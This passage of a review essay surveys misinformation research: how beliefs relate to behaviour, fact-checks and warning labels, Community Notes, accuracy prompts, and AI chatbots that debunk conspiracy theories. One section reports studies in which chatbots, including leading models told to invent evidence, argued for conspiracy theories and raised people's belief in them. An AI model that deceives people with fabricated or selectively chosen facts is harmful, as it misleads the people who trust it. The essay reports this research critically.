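Most of this research stops at what people believe, although the usual worry about false content is what people might do. Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, examined 149 articles and found that many assumed a chain from misinformation to false beliefs to harmful behaviour. Almost none of the studies tested the whole chain. Except for one priming experiment, which measured how fast people tapped, they either asked people what they intended to do or found that harmful behaviour was more common where false claims were circulating.

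Adams and colleagues also argue that accurate health information is usually not enough to change behaviour, so it is odd to assume that false information is enough. This is a useful warning, but the two cases may differ, because a health campaign has to get people to book an appointment and turn up, whereas a false scare about a vaccine only has to make them delay getting it.

Neither the rationalist account's discernment scores nor the sociopolitical account's measures of worldview show whether anyone acted on a belief. Adams and colleagues suggest also measuring conviction, for example by asking how long someone has held a belief, how often they think about it and how much time they would give to it. They also recommend "choice blindness" experiments, in which researchers secretly reverse some of a person's answers to political questions. Many people don't notice the change, though those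 with extreme views are more likely to notice. Someone who calls a headline true and later defends the opposite answer probably didn't believe it firmly.

The reliance on American participants is another problem. Borukhson and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where partisan divisions are less clear-cut. Americans' party, ideology and choice of news also tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which explains a belief. Researchers could separate them more easily in a country like Hungary, where the opposition in 2019 was ideologically mixed. If dislike of the government matters more, its socialist and far-right opponents should believe the same false stories about it. If ideology matters more, each group should believe mainly the stories that fit its own.

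### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Researchers could extend the random-team experiment by also varying how much reason people have to trust a source. Participants would be assigned to teams by a coin toss they could see. For a week, they would read reports from an invented news service and learn which were accurate. The service would be reliable for half the participants and unreliable for the rest. Participants would then judge new claims from the service about both teams, either quickly or with plenty of time. The predictions below are inferences from each account.

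| What researchers vary | Classical reasoning | Motivated reasoning | Sociopolitical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Little effect once people stop to think | People accept flattering claims more readily | Some effect, because group loyalty matters |
| The service's record | Careful people adjust their trust to the record | The record matters less when a claim flatters the team | A large effect, even among careful people |
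| Time to think | People accept fewer false claims about either team | The gap between teams grows, especially among reflective people | Little improvement if the record they saw was misleading |

To test the last prediction in the table, researchers would have to show some participants a misleading selection of the service's reports, so that these participants could reason well and still trust the wrong source. The researchers would need to explain the deception to them afterwards.

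The claims should be new to participants. In a political version, researchers could use official statistics due out the following week and ask whether, say, burglaries have risen or fallen. No participant could have seen a fact-check, and the researchers couldn't pick only easy cases because they wouldn't know the answers either. They could randomly choose whether each person reads "risen" or "fallen", so that a claim about the same statistic would suit some participants' political views and conflict with others'.

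Researchers should also measure prior beliefs and trust several weeks beforehand. Suppose a woman gives a claim a 40% chance of being true and thinks a newspaper is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. After reading the report, she should put the chance at 67%. If people with the same starting views put it at 75% when the claim helps their party and 58% when it hurts their party, their earlier beliefs and trust can't explain the 17-point gap. But loyalty might already have influenced their trust in the newspaper, so this method can't replace assigning people to teams at random.

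Experiments outside the laboratory could follow people for longer and record what they do. Adams and colleagues describe a possible test of whether climate misinformation changes how much meat people eat in a canteen over the next few days. They suggest that a stronger test would give new misinformation to people who already hold extreme false beliefs and see whether they act on it. This stronger test would be hard to justify ethically because it would succeed only if it caused harmful behaviour.

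A safer approach would be to pay randomly chosen volunteers to replace a misleading outlet with a more reliable one for several months. Researchers could ask them what they believed and whom they trusted and, with their permission, check their vaccination records. If the volunteers' trust changed first, and their beliefs and behaviour followed, that would support Rabb's view that institutions shape the worldviews people reason from. If they became better at judging new claims but their trust didn't change, the classical account would explain the result better.

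## Fact-checking and correction

If people believe false claims because they lack information, a good correction should change their minds. If they believe them out of loyalty to a group, a correction should fail, or they should accept it and go on supporting the same side. Rabb's position implies that someone who reasons soundly from a distorted picture of society may accept a correction from a source she trusts but find the next false claim of the same kind just as plausible. Most studies measure only belief in the corrected claim, which makes these accounts hard to tell apart.

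### What people believe afterwards

Fact-checks usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, according to the meta-analyses reviewed in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. They work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. Researchers have found them effective in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Rude corrections worked about as well as polite ones, and corrections from an algorithm worked about as well as those from another user.

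Even people who accept a correction tend to keep using the false claim in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. The participants had no political stake in the fire, so loyalty can't explain this. People apparently fail to work the correction into their understanding of the event, or don't remember it when they need it. Giving them another cause for the fire, such as arson, helps.

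The effect of a correction also fades, because people forget the correction or forget that it came from a credible source. Few studies follow participants for long, though one found that some effect remained up to two years later. Fading is a particular problem online, where people may see a single fact-check but keep seeing the false claim, which then becomes more familiar.

Some researchers have worried that corrections make people believe falsehoods more strongly. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" among conservatives, who became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Later studies have rarely found the effect. That counts against the idea that unwelcome facts usually provoke people into defending their side, but it is consistent with the identity model, which only requires that people accept unwelcome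 corrections less readily than welcome ones.

General doubt may be a more common side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The interventions reduced false beliefs but also made people more suspicious of true information. This amounts to raising the acceptance threshold, which does harm when most news is true.

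The experiments also require participants to read the correction, whereas in practice people inclined to believe a claim often avoid fact-checks of it.

### Corrected facts and unchanged loyalties

Nyhan and colleagues, in the work mentioned earlier, found that Donald Trump's supporters accepted fact-checks of his claims but didn't like him any less. This fits the prediction that people will change their minds about the fact but not about the politician.

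A voter who cares only about the truth might respond in much the same way, even though the response looks like loyalty. Suppose she is 80% sure that her candidate is more honest than most politicians. She thinks an honest candidate has an 80% chance of making a serious false claim during a campaign, and a dishonest one is certain to make one. When she learns that her candidate has made such a claim, her confidence should fall only to 76% (0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1)).

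Misinformation itself also affects attitudes much less than it affects beliefs. Voters may have many reasons for supporting a candidate, so researchers could test loyalty better by asking them in advance for their main reason and then correcting the false claim behind it. If a woman says she supports a mayor because he cut crime, then accepts that crime rose but supports him just as strongly, she probably had another motive.

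A worldview is broader still. To show that a correction changed someone's worldview, researchers would need to find that the person afterwards trusted different people or judged new claims on related subjects differently.

### Warning labels and distrust of fact-checkers

Platforms often condense a correction into a label that says fact-checkers have rated a post false. Such a label might be useless for the many people who distrust fact-checkers. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper about Twitter's crowd-sourced alternative, cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side.

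In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) first tested a measure of trust in fact-checkers on 1,000 people. They then pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who saw true and false posts either without warning labels or with labels on most of the false ones. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were smaller (12.9% and 16.7%) but still reliable.

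A fact-checker's label can be informative even to a reader who distrusts fact-checkers. Suppose two readers each give a headline a 50% chance of being true. The first thinks fact-checkers label 90% of false stories and 10% of true ones, so a label should lower her estimate to 10%. The second thinks fact-checkers are biased against his party, and that they label 90% of false stories that favour the party and 60% of true stories that do. If the headline favours his party, a label should still lower his estimate to 40%.

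The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' two explanations for why warning labels affect even people who distrust fact-checkers. These people may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry that sharing a post with a warning will hurt their reputation. The second explanation has some support, since the labels had about two thirds of their average effect on sharing among distrustful participants, but less than half of their average effect on belief.

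In these experiments most false posts had labels, which is rarely true on a real platform. This matters because of the implied truth effect. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Readers may assume that someone has checked every story. If half of all stories are false and fact-checkers catch 90% of those, only 9% of unlabelled stories are false, so the assumption is sensible. If they catch 20%, the figure is 44%, and a missing label is only weak evidence that a story is true.

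### Chatbots and conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for correction because believers often distrust official sources and can treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Many researchers therefore assumed that no brief argument could change believers' minds for long.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand challenged this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against it over three rounds of conversation, responding to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

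The same researchers have since tried to find out why it works. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in a study of 1,290 believers. In a second study, of 903 believers, they tested whether a conversation was needed.

| Version | Study | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
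| AI told to keep its replies short | 1 | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 1 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI turned to stories and feelings, for example by asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The first study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so friendliness or a neutral tone may still help a little. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and precise detail, so we can't tell whether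 the facts, the sources or the detail mattered most.

These results support the classical account's claims about knowledge more than its claims about thinking. People who discussed their belief without receiving evidence also had time to reflect, but they changed their minds much less. In data from the 2024 study, people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs also changed them more, although they reported this willingness about 12 days after the conversation.

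The findings fit poorly with the view that believers mainly want to protect an identity. Rabb's account accommodates them more easily than Kahan's. If believers reason well from bad information, relevant evidence should change their minds, provided they trust its source. In pooled data from three experiments, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more, but people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points.

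Social ties made no clear difference, but the estimates don't rule one out. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, belief fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 points for participants overall. Belief fell by 9.8 points when people called it very important to their worldview, and by 14.7 when it was less important. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but both were in the direction a sociopolitical theorist would expect.

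The change was limited. After the standard conversation in the second study, average belief was 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. About 23% of participants who had started above the midpoint ended below it. All participants had agreed to take part in a paid survey, whereas a committed believer at home can close the chat window.

Learning that one theory is false doesn't necessarily make people better judges of other claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged real and fabricated news items, each consisting of a headline and an image. Talking to a chatbot improved their judgments by 21% on average while they had its help. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the AI. This is possible,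 but the sample was small and each unaided test used only a few new items. Boredom could also explain the decline, since everyone had used the chatbot and there was no comparison group.

### Chatbots that promote false beliefs

People who change their minds when a chatbot presents convincing facts may also do so when the facts are invented. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it.

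In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Participants also thought the AI gave better arguments and more new information when it argued for the theory. But belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard the case against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

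Corrections still worked. After the first experiment, another conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to nearly six points below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and told participants that the AI had misled them.

Telling the AI to use only accurate information reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the fall was still 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the AI didn't do so, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Rabb's complaint about checking one statement at a time also applies here, since a fact-checker could approve every sentence and miss the deception.

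The last experiment compared four leading models of the time, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A higher share of false claims did not mean more persuasion, since Claude raised belief the most even though only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

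People were more careful about what they would post. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for a theory, that proportion rose by no more than nine points with any model. As with warning labels, concern for their reputation may have made people cautious.

These participants had several rounds to question what they heard, but many still came to believe false claims they could not easily check.

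### Who delivers the correction

Chatbots may become less persuasive if people start to see them as political opponents. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger version of the message also showed a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

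On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. It also lowered the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign of motivated reasoning. But someone who has just learned that a source may be biased has good reason to question it harder. The warning also worked about as well whether or not the belief suited the person's party. Distrust of the source explains this more easily than a wish to protect a particular conclusion.

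Most of the persuasive effect remained, which again suggests that the content of an argument matters more than its source, though the source can still help. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* recommends corrections from trusted religious, political and community leaders. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, tested a version of this with 682 Americans. Participants read partisan fake news and then an AI verdict that cited a source on their own side, a source on the other side or a third party. Citing a source on their own side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured their side. This fits the Bayesian prediction that a partisan source is most convincing when it goes against its own side.

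Some researchers hope that AI verdicts will seem more neutral than human ones. Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a false post about one of the parties, followed by a correction. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people trusted human experts most overall but tended to reject their corrections when they were politically unwelcome. This partisan gap was smaller when the correction came from AI or from a crowd. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), labels from AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform all reduced trust in false posts, and AI labels reduced it most. The labels had small effects on sharing, and those from other users had no reliable effect.

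Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility, and others a media-bias rating from the company Ground News. The title overstates the result, because the Ground News ratings raised perceived accuracy slightly more on average. ChatGPT's influence was more even across political groups, while conservatives responded less to Ground News. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because a bias rating tells readers which side an outlet is on, whereas ChatGPT told them whether the headline was accurate.

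Participants followed ChatGPT's verdicts closely, rating headlines highest when it labeled them accurate and lowest when it labeled them inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that people of every party trust could correct many errors, but it could also mislead people when its verdicts are wrong.

### Community Notes

X and Meta now rely heavily on users to write and rate corrections. On both platforms, a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The original version, described in *Birdwatch*, models the rating that user u gives note n as

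rating ≈ μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating and i(u) is how generously the user tends to rate. The product f(u) × f(n) is the part of the rating that comes from a match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's appeal across viewpoints and must be high for the note to appear. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so it needs no data on party affiliation.

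Suppose 90 raters have one viewpoint and 10 have the opposite one. All 90 like Note A, but only one of the 10 does. Note B appeals to 75% of each group. Note A would win a simple vote by 91% to 75%. But if we ignore the first two terms and give the two groups equal weight, Note A's cross-viewpoint score is 0.55 and Note B's is 0.75.

In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated the trustworthiness of notes that explained what was wrong at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Warnings without an explanation scored 0.59 when they came from experts and 0.57 when they came from the community. The extra trust therefore seems to come from the explanation, since people trusted the community slightly less than experts when neither gave a reason. Trump supporters rated the explanatory notes at 0.58 and Biden supporters rated them at 0.68.

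Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts on X fell by almost half once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was little more than a tenth, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) likewise concludes that delays limit the overall effect. It also cites research in which notes worked especially well against rumours that people wanted to be true, while links to related news worked better against rumours that frightened them.

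Meta has replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with notes. According to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the company is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking continues for now. A fact-checker's "false" rating often reduced how widely a post spread, whereas a note does not. Meta notifies some people who reposted or commented on a post before it received a note, which may partly make up for delays. In July, Elon Musk announced that X would also message users about posts that receive notes, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*.

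Meta reports more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors and 50,000 published notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares these figures with the roughly 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The gap is large partly because Meta's software copied fact-checkers' labels onto matching posts. Mündges writes that every copy of a post needs its own note, but Meta's page describes a way to add notes to near-identical posts if enough contributors agree.

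The two systems also cover different claims. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under fact-checking. But Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter were about politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

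Requiring agreement across viewpoints probably makes notes more trustworthy, but it also lets either side block a correction it dislikes. Accurate notes may therefore not appear on the most divisive claims, where partisan bias does the most harm. Meta's Oversight Board has asked the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

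AI now writes many of the Community Notes on X. Mündges cites an analysis in which eight AI writers produced 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, DiResta reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Human raters still decide which notes appear, as X's team explains in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). AI can write notes faster than people, but each note needs approval from raters who usually disagree with one another, and their time is limited. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters' reluctance to make an effort could undermine the system.

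## Accuracy prompts and other platform nudges

An accuracy prompt is a short message that gets people thinking about accuracy, for example by asking whether an unrelated headline is true. It is meant to stop people from sharing a false post before they spread it, whereas corrections usually arrive after they have begun to. Like other nudges, it leaves people free to do what they like and doesn't pay them to change. It needs no fact-checker, because it doesn't refer to any particular post.

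### The gap between belief and sharing

Accuracy prompts rest on the inattention account of sharing, which holds that people can often tell that a story is false and would rather not spread it, but on social media they are thinking about something else, such as whether their friends will like the post. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) compared this account with two alternatives. People might share a false story because they believe it, or because they care less about accuracy than about other things, such as helping their party.

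In their first study, about 1,000 Americans saw 36 political headlines, half of them false, and separate groups judged accuracy and sharing.

| | Increase if the headline was true | Increase if it suited the participant's politics |
|---|---|---|
| Called it accurate | 55.9 points | 10.1 points |
| Would consider sharing it | 5.9 points | 19.3 points |

One false headline claimed that over 500 "migrant caravaners" had been arrested with suicide vests. 16% of Republicans called it accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it. Mistaken belief can't explain a gap that large. A preference for partisanship over accuracy could, but participants most often said it was "extremely important" to share only accurate content.

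People may give that answer because it sounds good, so Pennycook and colleagues later ran a study with 710 people to estimate how much each explanation contributed. Some participants rated the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. For every 100 false headlines that the control group would have shared, these participants shared about 49, of which they had rated 33 accurate and 16 inaccurate. The researchers therefore attribute 33% of the sharing to mistaken belief, 16% to preference and 51% to inattention.

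The figure for inattention is probably too high. Someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to say she would share it, even if she knew it was false all along and didn't care. The study would then count her as inattentive.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, 52.1% of respondents said they would share a false article about vaccines and infertility on Facebook, but 13.8% did when given the chance straight afterwards.

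### From surveys to social media

In the standard test of a prompt, participants rate the accuracy of one non-political headline and then decide which other headlines they would share. Researchers measure sharing discernment, or how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a single prompt nearly tripled discernment. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect. They then added 882 people and found a small effect.

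The two studies disagree less than this suggests. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) compares the effect sizes. Prompted participants favoured true headlines by 0.14 standard deviations in both the original study and the replication, while unprompted participants favoured them by 0.05 in the original and 0.10 in the replication. The original result sounds dramatic mainly because unprompted participants' preference for true headlines was so close to zero.

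*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pools all 20 relevant experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 10% (from 0.34 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1) and had no reliable effect on true ones. The reduction was 8% when participants rated a single headline and about 16% when this was combined with further prompts.

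The prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that seemed least plausible. Across the 15 experiments with suitable data, the average correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it was 0.77. The inattention account predicts this, because people who stop to think can reject only what they recognise as false. A prompt therefore does little to stop people sharing falsehoods they find convincing. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes a 16-country study in which prompts improved sharing intentions in some countries, but not in those where people were more inclined to believe the misinformation.

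Prompts also had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. This casts some doubt on a remedy meant for inattentive people, although the researchers measured attention after the prompt, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Pennycook and colleagues ran an early test on a real platform by sending private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. Each message asked the user to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sites they linked to rose by 0.007 from 0.34. On the same scale, fact-checkers rated Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The improvement was statistically reliable but tiny. It came from retweets without comment, which take little thought, and not from posts users had written or commented on. Every message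 was about accuracy, so part of the effect could have come from simply being contacted.

Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report two much larger trials. On Facebook, a Meta research team randomly assigned 33 million users either to see ordinary adverts or to have about three of them replaced with accuracy prompts over three weeks. On Twitter, academics showed people about three prompts a day in three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. Outside the United States, *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which prompts reduced sharing but warning flags and links to related articles did not.

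| Test | Prompt | Change in sharing of false or low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 710 Americans | Rating every headline before deciding | About −51% |
| 20 pooled survey experiments | Various short prompts | −10% |
| Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria | Nudge to consider accuracy | −4.9% |
| Facebook users who had recently shared misinformation | One advert, effect over the next hour | −2.6% |
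| The same Facebook users | About three adverts, effect over three weeks | No detectable change |
| Twitter users who had recently shared low-quality content | About three adverts a day for 8 to 22 days | −3.7% |
| The same Twitter users, if they saw any of the adverts | About three adverts a day for 8 to 22 days | −6.3% |

The measures differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the effect clearly shrinks as the prompt becomes easier to ignore. Only about 60% of the Twitter users assigned to see the adverts saw even one. Software and ratings of whole websites also misclassify some content, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

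The Twitter effect showed no sign of wearing off, perhaps because the campaign used 50 different videos. Neither trial detectably reduced the sharing of other content. But the researchers found no benefit in a fourth Twitter experiment, whose 81,290 users were less active and had not recently shared low-quality news. When they pooled all four experiments, the effect was no longer statistically reliable. Lin and Pennycook conclude that platforms should show prompts often and aim them at people who have recently shared misinformation.

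### Conservatives and strong partisans

Some critics argued that prompts do little for American conservatives, who share more false news than liberals on average. Researchers from both sides of the dispute therefore jointly analysed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. In all 70 statistical models they tried, prompts improved the quality of what Republicans or conservatives shared. However, the size of the effect depended on party for prompts that used a single headline.

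In Pennycook and Rand's own pooled data, prompts also worked less well for Republicans, but only among participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The more representative samples showed no reliable party difference. Lin and Pennycook found no significant party difference on Twitter either, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out one about as large as the prompts' overall effect.

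Party affiliation is also a crude measure of commitment. The APA statement on health misinformation cites a study in which prompts had no effect on samples of US conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. Some researchers expect prompts to fail on posts about "sacred values", those central to a person's political identity, and think such posts make up much of the misinformation that spreads.

In the pooled experiments, however, prompts improved sharing more for headlines that suited a participant's politics, probably because people were already readier to share those. The prompt also made sharing less partisan in Gawronski and colleagues' test. Ordinary partisans therefore seem to share some falsehoods that suit their politics without much thought. We can learn little from these averages about the most devoted partisans, who could do much of the sharing even if they are a small part of a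 sample.

### Rival explanations of sharing

People may share a story they doubt because it damages the other party. The APA statement cites research in which dislike of the other side predicted sharing better than warmth towards one's own. Ceylan and colleagues argue instead that likes and comments train people to share automatically. They point out that people who shared more false headlines also shared more true ones, with a correlation of 0.73 in one of their studies. In their first study, the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared.

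Ceylan and colleagues then asked 839 people to rate the accuracy of 16 headlines either before or after deciding which to share. Rating accuracy first reduced the proportion of false headlines that people shared from 13% to 9%, but the researchers concluded that it did not work for the most habitual sharers.

Their data don't support that conclusion, according to *Report #12* (2025) from Transparent Replications, a project that checks recent psychology papers. Ceylan and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompt's effects on more and less habitual sharers, which would also happen if the prompt helped everyone equally. The evaluators also found that one of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading, and that the "weak habit" group was hypothetical, because its score was below the lowest possible on the scale. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how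 serious these problems are.

The comparison also depends on how researchers measure discernment. By the study's estimates, people with strong habits shared 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, while people with weak habits shared 13% and 3%. Ceylan and colleagues compare the odds of sharing true and false headlines, and by that measure the weak-habit group is more discerning. Pennycook and Rand subtract the percentage of false headlines shared from the percentage of true ones, which gives the habitual sharers the higher score, 16 points to 10.

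Apart from habit, people may share falsehoods because they expect to be rewarded. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) describes a survey in which 51% of social media users agreed that they would reshare possibly inaccurate content if their network would find it engaging or entertaining. This is hard to reconcile with people's claims that they value accuracy, unless they do value it but find likes more tempting.

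Others share falsehoods out of hostility to the political system. Psychologists call the wish to disrupt the existing order a "need for chaos", and people who have it may not care which party a rumour hurts. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out that an accuracy prompt should have no meaningful effect on such people, or on trolls, because they already know the content is false.

People sometimes have more innocent reasons for sharing claims they are unsure about. In *No one is immune to misinformation*, a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, about 38% of those who explained why they had shared such claims wanted a second opinion, 37% found the claim interesting and 12% shared it for entertainment.

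The predictions below are partly inferences from each explanation.

| Why people share falsehoods | What a prompt should do |
|---|---|
| They aren't thinking about accuracy | Reduce sharing of stories they can recognise as false |
| They believe the story | Little, and it may even make them more confident about sharing |
| They want to help their side or hurt the other | Little for congenial stories, least of all among strong partisans |
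| They share out of habit | Little for frequent sharers, or a brief interruption before the habit returns |
| They want likes and attention | Little while popular falsehoods still earn both |
| They want to disrupt the system | Nothing |

Inattention explains the survey results best, because the effect of prompts is concentrated on implausible headlines and isn't smaller for politically congenial ones. Prompts might also work by reminding people that sharing falsehoods looks bad. Pennycook and colleagues found that prompts did not change how important participants thought accuracy was to their friends, but a reminder could work without changing that.

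The platform trials are consistent with a larger role for explanations other than inattention. If inattention caused half of all false sharing and the adverts reliably got people to think about accuracy, we would expect a bigger reduction than 4% to 6%. Either the adverts rarely hold people's attention, or much of the remaining sharing has other causes. The Facebook effect disappeared over three weeks, which could reflect a brief lapse in attention or a returning habit equally well.

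### Changing norms, rewards and reach

A sociopolitical theorist would expect people to respond more to their own group than to a general reminder about accuracy. Clara Pretus and colleagues tested this by adding a "misleading" count next to the count of likes on a post. In their American experiments, the count made participants less willing to share inaccurate partisan posts, and it worked better than an accuracy prompt. It was also more effective when the judgments came from members of the participant's own party than from users in general. In Britain, where politics were less polarised, the source of the judgments made no difference.

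This supports the idea that group norms influence sharing, but the comparison with prompts isn't quite fair. People who see the count learn that a particular post is misleading, as they would from a fact-check label, whereas people who see a prompt have to work that out themselves. The experiments also measured what people said they would share. On a real platform, the count would depend on partisans marking their own side's falsehoods as misleading, and they may be reluctant to do that for the claims that matter most to them. Organised groups could also use the count to discredit true stories.

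Ceylan and Wood propose a Trust button alongside the Like button, so that accurate posts earn approval too. Receiving trusts gives people a reason to keep sharing accurate posts, which a prompt doesn't do once it has disappeared. In their simulations of Facebook, people gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, even when the accurate posts conflicted with their politics. People who received trusts then shared accurate posts more often, including dull ones, and false but interesting posts less often. The effect was larger after feedback on 80 posts than on 16.

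But this evidence is much thinner than that for prompts. It comes mainly from an unpublished manuscript, and no major platform has adopted the button. Ceylan and Wood call the effects of changing rewards long-lasting, but a laboratory session can't show what happens when likes and trusts compete for months. They also write that prompts limit sharing in self-reports but not in behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the Twitter and Facebook trials. Their real-world example is Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. Reddit has grown while some rivals have stalled, but people can vote for a post because it is funny, and the site differs from its rivals in many other ways.

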